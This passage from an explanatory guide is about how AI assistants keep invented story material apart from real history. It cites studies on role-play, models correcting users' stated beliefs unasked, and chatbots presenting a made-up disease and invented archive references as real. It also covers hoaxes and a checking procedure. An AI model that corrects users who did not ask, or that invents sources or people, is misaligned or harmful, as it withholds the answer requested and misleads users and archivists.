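| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's own identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Not applicable |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not applicable | 0% |

The consciousness conversation had a similar effect when Gemma wrote its own side. In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the scores swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Lampinen and colleagues take this as evidence that the model was adapting to a role rather than changing its underlying knowledge.

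The scores changed much less than in the role-play when the user asked for a science-fiction story and the model wrote one. They hardly changed after a story about a civilization inside the sun, and changed somewhat more after one about a language model, also named Gemma, that becomes conscious. The second story is the better comparison because its subject is close to that of the consciousness conversation.

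This suggests that an assistant playing Snow is more likely to carry something over from the fiction than one writing a chapter about him. Role-play has the same form as a factual conversation, since in both the user asks questions and the assistant answers in the first person. A requested story has a clear beginning and end, so a question that follows it is plainly not part of the story.

However, the researchers tested only two stories, neither of them historical. Their test questions also didn't tell the model whether to answer in character. A model that has just played a god for several turns may be doing what the user wants when it answers the next question as a god. The reversal shows that role-play changes a model's default answer, but the model might still give the real answer if the user clearly asked for it.

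A teacher should therefore make the change explicit, for example by writing "Stop playing Snow. Did removing the handle end the outbreak?" The chakras conversation provides some support for this, because the scores moved part of the way back when the researchers added an exchange in which the model criticized its earlier claims.

The table also shows that unrelated questions are a poor check. After the chakras conversation, Gemma still got 95% of general facts right, but none of the questions about chakras. A teacher who checks that "Snow" knows the boiling point of water learns very little about whether his account of cholera is reliable.

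Reading a "factual" direction inside the model wouldn't replace the claim record either, because the direction reversed specifically on the topics of the role-play, where the user would most need it to be reliable.

### When inventions cast doubt on real facts

Fiction in a conversation might also make a model less likely to accept true statements. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 21 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model classified true statements, such as "The city of Surat is located in India", as true, false or neither, before and after reading a list of 100 invented statements.

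Some of the lists came from well-known fiction. One statement places Bikini Bottom, the home of SpongeBob SquarePants, in the Pacific Ocean. Others used newly made-up words, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". The researchers calculated a retraction rate:

retraction rate = true statements accepted before but not after / true statements accepted before

The median rates across models were:

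| Invented statements in the prompt | Statements about cities | Definitions of words |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up words, patterned on real statements | 51% | 49% |
| Made-up words, patterned on fictional statements | 53% | 67% |
| Well-known fiction | 27% | 34% |
| Well-known fiction, only what is true in the story | 17% | 29% |

Statements about medicines showed a less clear difference.

Eliza is more like Norminsk than Bikini Bottom. A model's training data includes thousands of texts that treat Hogwarts as fictional, but its only information about Eliza is what the user has written. An original historical novel might therefore disrupt a model's judgement of real facts more than fan fiction would. If so, an assistant that has spent fifty turns on the Soho novel might start to hedge about the real death toll.

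The lists were very unlike a novel, though, because they contained bare statements with no plot, and the prompt gave no reason for them. After 100 statements that are neither true nor false, a model may simply predict that the next one will be the same.

Dies and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether a statement is true. When they relabelled the invented statements as true and retrained the probes, the probes stopped accepting fewer than 8% of the true statements they had accepted before. This suggests that the model still had the knowledge when its answers changed, although retraining a probe differs from adding a list to a prompt.

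The facts the models withdrew followed a pattern. In 15 of the 21 models, the withdrawn statements included a cluster about rare or obscure things, such as ptomaine, an old term for substances once blamed for food poisoning. Much of what a novelist wants to know about parish nursing in 1854 is just as obscure.

### Invented events in training data

A carry-over error can also reach models that weren't part of the conversation. If the novelist's blog presents Hannah Treadwell as a real nurse, a developer may train another model on the post. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) studied what models learn from such documents.

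Researchers had GPT-4o invent 100 events, with people and places, and describe each one in news articles, social media posts, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. GPT-4o also wrote questions about the events, and the researchers removed any it could answer without seeing the documents. They then further trained several Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text.

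The models got better at multiple-choice questions about the invented events, and the larger ones improved most. They learned least from plain lists of the invented facts, even though they memorized them almost perfectly, and much more from documents in varied styles. By analogy, a later model would probably learn more about Treadwell from a blog post, a local news story and an encyclopedia entry than from repeated copies of one list of characters.

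But the models improved almost as much on questions about events that the researchers had left out of the training data. The models must have learned something more general, perhaps the kinds of names and outcomes that GPT-4o tends to invent. Kirchenbauer and colleagues couldn't separate this from learning the facts. They also didn't ask the models whether the events had really happened, so a model could answer correctly while treating the events as fiction.

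Sutradhar and Roger ran the real-or-fictional test on 25 versions of Qwen3-8B, each trained on about 10,000 documents that treated one false claim as true. The names in the test were unrelated to those claims, yet the average score for made-up names rose from 0.008 to 0.343. This is some evidence that training on one falsehood made the models more likely to accept others. The score for famous fictional names rose much less, from 0.002 to 0.063.

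Another version learned from documents about more than 1,000 false facts, but each document followed a tag that stated its fact. This version scored made-up names at only 0.116. The tags may have helped by letting the model connect each false claim with its prompt. Its training also included ordinary conversations and documents about true facts, which may explain part of the difference.

### Questions about what someone believes

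Models can also answer a question about the world when the user asked about something else. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested 15 models on the difference between facts, knowledge and beliefs in *Belief in the Machine*. In one task, the user states a belief and then asks whether they hold it. The answer is yes even if the belief is false. The models got this right 92.1% of the time for true beliefs but only 54.4% of the time for false ones.

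Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) describes a published study of 24 models and 13,000 questions, in which the models tended to correct a user's false belief instead of acknowledging it. Models released from May 2024 onwards, starting with GPT-4o, were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, compared with 38.6% for older models. The newer models were much better at identifying false statements, with 91.5% accuracy compared with 71.5%, but they still corrected people who hadn't asked almost as often.

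This is closely related to needless correction. Suppose the novelist writes, "I believe the handle ended the outbreak. Remind me what I believe, because I'm giving my view to a character." A model that only corrects the history hasn't answered the question, so the assistant should repeat the belief and can then mention briefly that the attacks were already falling.

Models did better when the belief was someone else's. In sentences such as "Mary believes that…", false beliefs reduced the newer models' accuracy by only 1.6%, compared with 15.5% for the older ones. A model should therefore find it easier to state what William Farr believed about bad air than to acknowledge a user's own false belief. Stories may be easier too, since "in my novel" shows that the claim isn't the user's opinion, but the study didn't include stories.

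Reasoning may help newer models keep invention and fact apart. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) covers puzzles that test a related skill, keeping track of what different people know and believe. Models including GPT-5 and Claude handled altered versions of the puzzles better when they reasoned before answering, and they sometimes worked through each person's point of view without being told to. GPT-5 and Claude still failed some of the altered puzzles completely, and the puzzles don't measure whether a model corrects its user. Whether the strongest models of late 2026 still correct their users is an open question.

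### Honesty training and the quality of fiction

Early tests suggested that models lacked a stable picture of the real world from which to build a fictional one. In *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation*, Khatun and Brown (2024) tested nine models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, on 885 statements ranging from plain facts to conspiracy theories and fiction. They asked about each statement in five ways, such as "Is this true?", "Is this true in the real world?" and "I believe the following statement is false… Do you think I am right?"

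Only two models, Zephyr 7B and GPT-4 Turbo, gave fairly consistent answers. GPT-3 often agreed with whichever side the user took. It told one user that affirmative action was necessary and another that it wasn't.

Khatun and Brown then asked four of the models for short stories in which a given statement was true. All the stories based on fictional statements followed the same pattern. If the statement was that unicorns exist, the characters believed they didn't until somebody found one. None of the stories took place in a world where unicorns had always been ordinary animals. The models seemed unable to build a world around an invention.

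These findings are now mainly of historical interest, since the models date from 2023 or earlier. The two experiments also measured different things, because someone can have confused opinions about conspiracy theories and still write a consistent fantasy.

More recently, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) argued in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* that developers train assistants to be truthful, direct and clear, whereas fiction needs liars, unreliable narrators and secrets that the author holds back. In fiction, they write, "fabrication and deception are not failures; they are narrative devices". An assistant trained too heavily to be truthful, direct and clear may explain every motive and turn scenes into moral commentary.

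The researchers work for Pageshift Entertainment, which develops models for writing books. They trained Ministral 3 14B Base, a model without the usual assistant training, on about 6,000 public-domain books with detailed plans. In their evaluation, the resulting model wrote better than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

That result is consistent with their argument but doesn't prove it. The company's model differed from the other two in its training books, its planning method and its purpose, so honesty training may have had little to do with the outcome. The base model may also have had some assistant training, because it could still solve about half of a set of school mathematics problems after learning to write books. A fairer test would give honesty training to one of two copies of the same model, then train both on the same novels.

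OpenAI's honesty rule allows characters to lie, but training can teach a model to avoid false statements in general, even where the rule permits them. Such a model may make Eliza's lie to the parish board too obvious or have the narrator explain it away.

Zierstek and colleagues also report that their model, when asked for historical fiction, sometimes brought in real historical figures who added nothing to the story. They suspect leftover effects of assistant-style training, but they didn't test that explanation and don't report how often this happened. The training books are another possible cause, since nineteenth-century historical novels are full of real kings and generals.

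Adding a real person unnecessarily gives the assistant more to track in the claim record. If Florence Nightingale walks through Eliza's ward for no particular reason, the assistant has to invent where she stood and what she said, and readers may take those details for history. An assistant should bring in a real person only if the user asks for one or the plot needs one, since an invented matron can usually fill the same role.

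Material in the prompt can also influence a story against the user's wishes. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), researchers gave models a secret word and told them not to reveal it while writing a story. Most models still wrote stories related to the word. With "lighthouse" as the secret, Claude Opus 4.6 described an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. When told to actively hide the word, models tended to avoid its meaning, so the secret still shaped the story. Opus, for example, hid "patience" with a story about smashed crockery and fast driving.

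This evidence is useful because it comes from much stronger models than most of the other experiments used. It suggests that telling an assistant to ignore a chapter's rejected ending may not keep that ending out of the next draft. It doesn't show whether details from a story leak into factual answers, which would be a more serious problem.

### Stronger models and missing tests

The experiments give mixed results on whether the remaining problems shrink as models grow. In the role-play study, the internal shift was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma than in the largest one, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. Larger models adapt better to context, so they stay in character better and are perhaps harder to bring out of it. Larger models also learned more from the documents about invented events. But the largest model that Sutradhar and Roger trained was the most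 likely to name its prompt as the source. None of these studies included the strongest assistants available at the end of 2026, and most of the models they tested were far smaller.

Several recent projects have produced materials that a better test could use. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) treats fictional truth as a separate category, with about 1,200 statements such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" and their false counterparts, alongside a similar number about the real world. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025) tests whether models can spot plot holes, and uses Lewis's account of truth in fiction to include contradictions with what a story only implies.

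*Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026), which compares scenes in AI-written autobiography with the documented record of the person's life, probably comes closest to testing a mixed request. Like the history of Soho, a memoir has a real subject and gaps that a model is liable to fill with invented material. But a memoir's readers expect the whole book to be true, so the model never has to judge whether they want fact or fiction. In the Soho conversation, the assistant has to judge this at almost every turn, and the same names and dates appear in both the novel and the history.

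## Checking whether a person or source existed

A model can be wrong about which names are real, so an assistant sometimes has to look a person up. It doesn't need to look up Hannah Treadwell, the workhouse nurse, while it still has the claim record, which lists her as its own invention. But suppose the novelist puts Treadwell in a blog post about the nurses of Soho, and a year later a family historian reads the post and asks a different assistant whether she was real. That assistant has only the post, not the novel or the claim record. The post also says that Edwin Larcombe, a member of parliament whom the first assistant also invented, praised her in the House of Commons.

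People were inventing historical figures long before chatbots existed. Several well-documented cases show why others believed in them and what gave them away.

### Sources that copy one another

In February 2012, a university lecturer warned a class against using Wikipedia and mentioned a friend who had named himself there as the inventor of the toaster. The BBC's *Alan MacMasters* recounts that a student called Alex then changed the entry to credit the friend sitting next to him, Alan MacMasters, with inventing the toaster in Edinburgh in 1893. A year later, Alex created a separate article about MacMasters, with a photograph of Alex edited to look Victorian.

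The article lasted until 2022. More than a dozen books named MacMasters as the inventor, and a Scottish primary school held a day of activities in his memory. In 2018 the Bank of England longlisted him for the new £50 note, then dropped him after extra checks.

Alex kept adding sillier details, such as work on lighting for the London Underground. When the media repeated them, he cited those reports in the article. A reader who checked the footnotes would have found real publications that credited MacMasters, although the story came from one student's joke.

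Sources that copy one another don't count as separate evidence that a person existed. Suppose, for illustration, that an independent source is ten times as likely to turn up for a real person as for an invented one. If the odds start even, one such source raises the chance that the person existed to 91%, and a second raises it to 99%. If the only other sources are a dozen books that copied the first, the chance stays at 91%.

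The hoax ended because a 15-year-old schoolboy thought the photograph looked edited and said so on Reddit. Wikipedia's editors nominated the article for deletion within a day. The dates could also have exposed the hoax, because nobody had credited MacMasters with the toaster before February 2012, although he had supposedly invented it in 1893. By contrast, the experts the BBC consulted pointed to a 1909 patent, submitted by Frank Shailor for General Electric, as the first for a commercially successful toaster.

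### Inventions surrounded by real history

Yifan, a Chinese fantasy novelist, was looking for ideas on Chinese Wikipedia when he came across the great silver mine of Kashin. According to the article, 30,000 slaves and 10,000 freedmen had worked there, and Moscow had fought the princes of Tver for it from 1305 to 1485. Sixth Tone's *She Spent a Decade Writing Fake Russian History. Wikipedia Just Noticed* reports that the mine never existed and that an editor known as Zhemao had made it up. Over more than ten years, she wrote several million words of false history, creating 206 articles and adding to hundreds more.

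Zhemao's work was believable partly because much of it was true. Kashin is a real town, and Tver and Moscow really were rivals. She wrote in the flat style of an encyclopedia and used at least four accounts that lent one another credibility. Her profile listed a degree in Russian history, but she later admitted she had only finished high school. She also explained that she wrote most of the fake entries to fill gaps left by her first few. An assistant can also end up adding inventions to support earlier ones without meaning to, as when it invents a nursing school and then has to supply an opening date and a by-law.

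Yifan grew suspicious when he found that the Russian-language articles on the same subjects were shorter than the Chinese ones, or missing. He then followed a footnote about medieval mining and found that it cited a paper on automated mining in the 21st century. Zhemao had also cited a nonexistent Chinese translation of a well-known Russian history. Her footnotes seemed credible for years because few people tried to look them up.

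In 2008, students at George Mason University similarly used real history to invent Edward Owens, the "last American pirate". In their story, as retold in History News Network's *Historian T. Mills Kelly teaches history*, Owens was an oyster fisherman who lost his living in the crash of 1873, robbed boats in the lower Chesapeake Bay until the economy recovered, and died in 1938. The students were taking Lying About the Past, a course the historian T. Mills Kelly had designed to make them more sceptical. They also invented a student, Jane Browning, who blogged about discovering Owens. According to The Morning News' *Here There Be Monsters*, they filmed interviews with fake experts and wrote a Wikipedia article.

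The Owens story spread much less widely than the MacMasters story, though more than 1,200 people visited Browning's website and a *USA Today* blog featured it. Nobody caught the hoax before the class confessed in December 2008, as planned. In its final post, the class acknowledged that a man named Edward Owens had lived in 19th-century Virginia, though as far as the students knew he was not a pirate. A search for the name alone might have seemed to confirm the story.

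In a subtler version, a later class wrote accurate Wikipedia articles about four women murdered in New York between 1895 and 1897, then invented a man named Joe Scafe as a possible killer (Appelbaum, 2012, *How the Professor Who Fooled Wikipedia Got Caught by Reddit*). The accuracy of those articles was not evidence that Scafe existed. Reddit users became suspicious after 26 minutes because someone noticed that the articles were all new.

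### Trusting whoever passes the story on

Some people who believed in Owens had heard about him from colleagues they trusted. In the comments on Kelly's confession, Edwired's *You Were Warned* (2008), several said that they worked in online education and had been interested in how a student used a blog for research. They hadn't read the site as historians. Two had praised Browning for concealing her identity, which also made it impossible to check who she was.

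Trust played an even larger role in the hoax about Nat Tate, an American painter invented by the British novelist William Boyd. David Bowie's new imprint published Tate's biography in 1998, and Bowie hosted the launch in Jeff Koons's New York studio on the eve of April Fool's Day. On the book's jacket, Gore Vidal, who was in on the secret, praised the book, and Bowie wrote that he thought he owned one of Tate's paintings. The biography claimed that Tate had destroyed 99% of his work before jumping off the Staten Island ferry, which explained why nobody else had seen it.

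Lister (2016), in *David Bowie*, says he uncovered the hoax by checking addresses. He was covering the launch for *The Independent* and went to look for the gallery on 57th Street where Boyd claimed to have first seen a drawing by Tate. The street was real, but neither that gallery nor any of the others in the book existed. In an account reprinted by the Numismatic Bibliomania Society, however, Boyd describes Lister as one of the conspirators, who couldn't keep the story secret any longer.

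Whichever version is right, the galleries were a good thing to check, because Boyd had an explanation for the missing paintings but none for a missing business on a busy street. A gallery that never existed is strong evidence that Tate didn't either, but a real gallery would have been only weak evidence that he did, just as the real town of Kashin was weak evidence that its mine existed.

### Invented Holocaust victims

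Anyone can use AI to invent a person and a matching photograph in minutes. In 2025 a Facebook post named a curly-haired girl on a tricycle as Hannelore Kaufmann, a 13-year-old from Berlin who died in Auschwitz. Malay Mail's *‘Fantasy-land Auschwitz’* (2025), a report from the news agency AFP, states that no such victim existed and that the picture was AI-generated. Content creators, often based in South Asia, were producing such posts for money. AAP's *Australian Holocaust survivors turned into AI clickbait* traced most of the accounts it examined to Pakistan.

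Other posts were about real people. The Auschwitz Museum complained that a page called "90's History" copied victims' names, dates and life stories from the museum's own posts and added AI-generated pictures, according to PetaPixel's *Auschwitz Museum Asks Facebook Page to Stop Making AI Pictures* (2025). A second page, "Timeless Tales", used fake names and fake pictures. Someone who looked up a name from the first page could find a real victim and then trust the next post, about a person who never lived. EDMO's *Holocaust for Sale* also found genuine photographs altered with AI. An assistant should therefore check the name, the story and the picture separately.

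The news site Newsru.co.il exposed the posts on 20 May 2025, and the museum condemned them two days later. Jewish News' *Disgust at fake AI Holocaust victim images on social media* reported that Facebook's owner, Meta, told the museum the content broke none of its rules. Months later, Jewish News' *Facebook STILL hosting fake AI Holocaust images months after Meta alerted* found that such material was still online and drawing millions of views. Amateur Photographer's *Historians alarmed by fake AI Holocaust photos on Facebook* reported that about 40 German memorial sites, archives and museums published an open letter in January 2026 calling on platforms to act.

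The museum's spokesman, Pawel Sawicki, feared that invented victims would help people who deny the Holocaust. NDTV's *Auschwitz Museum Warns Against Fake AI Images Of Victims* quotes him as saying that "perhaps someone could claim that the whole thing is made up". An assistant can also do harm by denying that a real victim existed. Many victims left few records or none, so an assistant should never tell a family that a relative didn't exist just because a search found nothing.

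### An invented disease

The researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström made up a disease to find out whether chatbots would repeat it. She called it bixonimania, and it supposedly affected the eyes of people who used computers too much. In the *Nature* article *Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real*, she explains that she wanted any doctor to see through the name, since nobody would use the psychiatric term "mania" for an eye condition. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Bixonimania* (2026), two blog posts appeared on 15 March 2024, followed by two preprints (papers posted without peer review) on 26 April and 6 May.

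The preprints contained plenty of clues that they were fake. The lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, worked at a non-existent university in a non-existent Californian city. One paper thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy, from *Star Trek*. The funders were the University of Fellowship of the Ring and the Galactic Triad, according to Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet*.

Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* reports that Microsoft's Copilot was presenting the invented disease as real in April 2024. The first preprint about the disease was less than a week old at the end of that month, so Copilot may have had only the blog posts to draw on. Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* mentions several other popular chatbots that might have given users the same diagnosis.

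Three researchers in India made the mistake too, citing the preprints as genuine in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*. Their paper was retracted only after the hoax was discovered. Until then, an assistant that accepted anything cited in a peer-reviewed paper would have accepted bixonimania as real.

One planted disease can't show how often chatbots make this mistake, and the chatbots of 2024 are long out of date. But the clues were easy to check. Searching for Izgubljenovic's university or just reading the acknowledgements would have been enough. An assistant that reads only an abstract or a short extract will miss both clues.

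The disease bixonimania is now famous for being fake and has its own Wikipedia article, so a search for the name returns far more pages than it did in 2024. An assistant that counted results without reading them would be more likely to believe in the disease now than before the hoax came out.

### Records that archives can't find

Chatbots also invent the records in which a family historian might look for Treadwell. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned about this in December 2025, according to Library Learning Space (2026). The ICRC's *Important notice* lists made-up catalogue numbers, document descriptions and even platforms. Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* names two of the inventions, the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository.

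Such references waste the time of people outside the original conversation. The Library of Virginia estimates that ChatGPT generates 15% of the reference questions it receives by email, and some of these cite books or documents that don't exist. Librarians can rule out a made-up book fairly easily because a published book normally appears in many catalogues, but an original letter or ledger may exist only as one copy in one box. Sarah Falls of the library told Vergano that it is "much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist". The library plans to ask researchers to check their sources first and to disclose any that came from AI.

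The Red Cross notice also states that chatbots do no research and can't indicate that information is missing. This claim is too strong for an assistant with web search, and even the small models in *PhantomBench* usually rejected a made-up item when asked directly whether it existed. But the archivists are right that when a reference can't be found, it may be incomplete, the document may be in another institution, or a chatbot may have invented the reference.

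An assistant should look up a reference in the archive's catalogue before sending a user to the archive. If it can't open the catalogue, it should tell the user that it hasn't checked the reference, so the user can tell the archivist.

An AI-assisted audit of 2.5 million published medical articles found invented references in nearly 3,000 of them, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*. That is about one article in 800, but by early 2026 the rate of invented references was more than twelve times its earlier level, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*. The researchers suspect language models but haven't ruled out other causes, such as businesses that sell fake papers. Many of the invented references fit the topic and credit real researchers, so confirming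 that a cited author exists doesn't show that the cited work does.

### What a failed search proves

In February 2026 a Wikipedia editor searched for Jacob Isaacson, an American composer who had supposedly died in 1980. Google, Google Scholar and the Internet Archive produced only one mention, in the programme of a 2008 film festival. levon003 (2026) recalls in *Seventeen year Wikipedia hoax* thinking then that Isaacson was probably just very obscure, with a biography written by a relative or fan.

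That was a reasonable conclusion, because many real composers have left little trace online. The editor then found that the article's creator had edited only one other article, about the band Pram, and that a member of Pram had performed Isaacson's supposed work at the festival. The musician, Matt Eaton, answered an email to the band within an hour, saying he had made Isaacson up for the performance.

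The failed search was weak evidence because a search for a real minor composer might also have failed. How much a failed search proves depends on what share of real people of that kind would also be missing from the sources. Suppose, for illustration, that Larcombe, the member of parliament, and Treadwell, the nurse, are each as likely to be real as invented, and that an invented person leaves no trace. Suppose also that 2% of real members of parliament would leave no trace, compared with 70% of real ward nurses.

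| | Real people with no trace, out of 100 | Invented people with no trace, out of 100 | Chance that the person existed, if the search finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of parliament | 2 | 100 | 2 / 102, or about 2% |
| Ward nurse | 70 | 100 | 70 / 170, or about 41% |

In general, if *p* is the chance that the person was real before the search, and *m* is the share of real people like them who would leave no trace, then:

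chance that the person existed = *p* × *m* / (*p* × *m* + 1 − *p*)

The same failed search makes it very unlikely that Larcombe existed, but it's still quite possible that Treadwell did. Treadwell is in fact invented, but the search can't show that.

The result also depends on the quality of the search. If an assistant can open only some of the records and would miss 40 out of 100 real members of parliament, a failed search leaves a 29% chance that Larcombe existed. Spelling causes many such misses. *Sixth Tone* first printed the name of Kashin, a real town, with Zhemao's spelling, "Kashen", and a search under that spelling could easily miss the town. A Victorian nurse might appear under a married name, an initial or a clerk's guess at her surname.

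The assistant should also consider where a name came from. Larcombe and Treadwell appear in the same blog post, so once the assistant has found that Larcombe is almost certainly invented, it should trust the post less. If that lowers the chance that Treadwell was real from 50% to 10% before anyone searches for her, a failed search lowers it to about 7%. Checking the easiest claim can thus help the assistant judge the hardest, which is also why Lister's walk along 57th Street was worthwhile.

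Invented people often leave traces. MacMasters appeared in a dozen books, and Owens shared his name with a real man. Suppose that 20 out of 100 invented nurses share a name with someone in the records, and that a search finds 30 out of 100 real nurses. Only 30 of the 50 matches are then genuine, so a nurse with a match has a 60% chance of having existed. Matching her age, parish and job as well as her name would rule out most of the coincidences.

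Too much suspicion also leads to mistakes. *Sixth Tone* at first assumed that Kashin, like its mine, was fictional, and printed a correction after seeing a Russian news site identify the town. One reader of Kelly's blog, who knew that a hoax was coming, mistook a colleague's story about George Bernard Shaw for it. Lister read on Wikipedia that *Newsweek* had apparently concluded that he didn't exist either.

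### A checking procedure

An assistant that has to find out whether someone existed can work through these steps:

1. Look in the conversation and the claim record. If the user or the assistant invented the person, no search is needed.
2. Split the claim into parts. A woman called Hannah Treadwell may have lived in Soho without nursing there, and may have nursed there without any member of parliament hearing of her.
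3. Decide what records a real person would have left, before searching for them.
4. Look for sources from the person's own time.
5. Find the earliest mention, and count later ones that depend on it as a single source.
6. Open the sources that the page cites, and check that they exist and support the claim.
7. Look for signs that the page is itself fiction.
8. If the answer matters and is still unclear, suggest whom to ask.

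The third step makes it harder to explain away an empty result. The assistant should expect to find election results, lists of members and reports of debates for Larcombe, but much less for Treadwell. The 1851 census recorded occupations, but a nurse could easily have taken up the work after that. Many workhouse nurses were inmates who got little or no pay, so even a complete staff list might leave them out.

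In the fourth step, a record is "from the person's own time" only if somebody made it then. A modern web page dated 1854 doesn't count, and neither does a scan of unknown origin. The Owens class posted scanned documents, and one reader pointed out under Kelly's later post, *Was the Last American Pirate 'Authentic'?* (2010), that she couldn't have checked the local newspapers or the will the students cited. A student from the class replied to criticism there by noting that, apart from the real background, only a Wikipedia page, three videos and a blog supported the story.

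The fifth step would have caught most of these hoaxes. Nobody had mentioned Isaacson before 2008, or bixonimania before 15 March 2024. If every page about Treadwell appeared after the novelist's blog post, the assistant should treat them all as copies of it unless one cites something older. A recent first mention doesn't prove she was invented, since historians rediscover forgotten people. But a historian can normally name the document that led to the discovery, and other people can read it.

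The assistant should follow citations until it reaches a source that doesn't depend on another. After finding a cited book, it should also check that the book supports the claim, because Zhemao cited real publications for claims they had nothing to do with. If the assistant can see only a title or an abstract, it should say that it couldn't confirm the claim in the text.

For the seventh step, the assistant needs to read beyond the opening. In 2008 *GQ* published an article about animals attacking people that quoted an academic named Marcus Livengood. According to *The Morning News*, the writer revealed only in the final paragraphs that Livengood didn't exist. An assistant that relied on the first page or a search preview would have quoted him as an expert. Other warning signs are impossible institutions, names borrowed from films and publication around 1 April.

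Searching for the name together with words such as "hoax", "novel" or "character" also helps. For the pirate Owens, this could lead to George Mason University's own archive, whose entry for Kelly (2008), *Last American Pirate*, describes the project as a hoax and the student Jane as non-existent. The Wikipedia article on Owens became an account of the class project, so a current page may contradict an older copy or a model's training data.

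Often the quickest way to settle the question is to ask whoever first published the name. Treadwell's family historian could write to the novelist, who might remember where the name came from, as Eaton did. If the first assistant never explained that it had made the person up, the novelist may not know, but may still have the conversation with the assistant.

Few requests justify all eight steps. A name for a quiz needs less checking than a name for a family tree or a memorial, and a character who stays in the novel needs no check that she existed. But before the assistant names a corrupt member of the parish board in the novel, it should search for the name in case a real man of that name held the post. Finding no such man doesn't prove there wasn't one, so it is safer to choose an unusual name or leave the character unnamed.

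### Reporting the result

The assistant should tell the user where it looked and what the result means, because "I couldn't find her" could describe either a thorough search or a quick one. It can use wording like this:

| Outcome | Suggested wording |
|---|---|
| Found | "Henry Whitehead was a real curate in Soho in 1854, and he published his own account of the outbreak in 1867. I haven't found a source for the sermon that the post attributes to him." |
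| Not found | "I checked the members of the parliament that sat in 1854 and found no Edwin Larcombe. Those lists should include every member, so either somebody invented him or the post has his name wrong." |
| Not checkable | "I can't tell whether Hannah Treadwell existed. Every mention I found goes back to one blog post, and many workhouse nurses left no surviving record. The blogger may know where the name came from." |

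The assistant should say "found" only about what the source supports. If it confirms that Whitehead existed and says nothing about the sermon, the user may assume that it has confirmed the sermon too. It should say "not found" only when a real person would probably have turned up. Otherwise it should use the third wording, even after a long search.

"Not checkable" also covers records that survive but aren't online, and conversations in which the assistant has no search tool. Without a search tool, the assistant should write "I haven't looked this up" rather than "I found no record of her", which implies that it searched. It also shouldn't make up a plausible archive reference, since that would send the user and an archivist looking for something that may not exist.

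If the assistant keeps a claim record, it should label a confirmed person "real" and record the source. After a failed search, the label usually stays "unchecked", because the assistant rarely learns who invented a name. It should note where it looked, so that a later assistant doesn't repeat the search or mistake an empty result for proof that the person never existed.

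## Telling readers what was invented

The assistant may have labelled every invention in the Soho novel and checked every real person in it, but readers of the finished book don't see the labels or the checks. They read about a real pump, a real doctor and a nursing school in Marylebone that the assistant made up. Whether they need to know that the school is invented depends on what people remember from stories, which psychologists have been testing for more than thirty years.

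### What readers take away from a story

Gerrig and Prentice (1991), in *The Representation of Fictional Information*, used short stories to introduce made-up facts. Their first experiment showed that these facts affected readers' judgements about the real world. The second showed that readers still kept the material partly separate from the rest of what they knew. Gerrig and Prentice concluded that readers store fictional information in a hybrid form, partly merged with their real-world knowledge and partly separate from it.

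In three experiments reported in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) had people read short stories that mentioned true and false facts, then take a general knowledge quiz. In stories of this kind, a character might mention that Oslo is the capital of Finland. Readers used both the true and the false facts in their answers, and reading the stories repeatedly strengthened the effect. They knew they were drawing on the stories, but they also came to believe they had known the facts beforehand. This happened even with wrong answers that people rarely gave unless they had read the stories. A reader of the Soho novel might likewise remember the nursing school from the book and still feel sure of having heard about it somewhere else.

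In a later study, *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information*, Rapp, Hinze and colleagues (2013) gave 28 students a 19-page story about a kidnapping in which the characters discuss 16 topics, such as whether seat belts save lives. Each student read some of the claims in a true version and some in a false one, then judged whether related statements were true "in everyday life". They were wrong 29.4% of the time after reading a false claim and 14.5% of the time after reading a true one. Another 28 students, who read an unrelated detective story, were also wrong about 14.5% of the time, so the false claims had roughly doubled the errors and the true ones had made no difference.

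These students should have been able to tell which claims were correct, since a separate group shown the same pairs chose correctly about 92% of the time. *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013) similarly reports that readers repeated errors from stories even on general knowledge questions they had earlier answered correctly and with the highest confidence. They did so just as often for facts they had known as for facts they hadn't.

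The effect can also last. The review *Stories in Action* describes an experiment in which people read a story about a kidnapping and rated their beliefs either immediately or two weeks later. Those who answered after two weeks held their changed beliefs with more certainty. Butler, Dennis and Marsh (2012) found in *Inferring facts from fiction* that readers can also pick up errors the story never states, because they draw conclusions from its references to the real world. For example, someone who reads that a by-law forbade nurses to copy out the names of the dead may conclude that most nurses in 1854 could write.

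Other researchers have repeated the basic finding, though not every detail of it. In a 1997 experiment, students accepted false claims only from stories set at a university other than their own. *Fictional narratives change beliefs* describes three exact replications with mixed results, so Londoners may also pick up errors about Soho. Salovich, Imundo and Rapp (2022), in *Story stimuli for instantiating true and false beliefs about the world*, moved the test online and replaced the long story with scenes of 125 to 150 words. False claims again led to more mistakes, and true claims led to fewer, unlike in the kidnapping story. Readers of false claims also became less confident in their correct answers.

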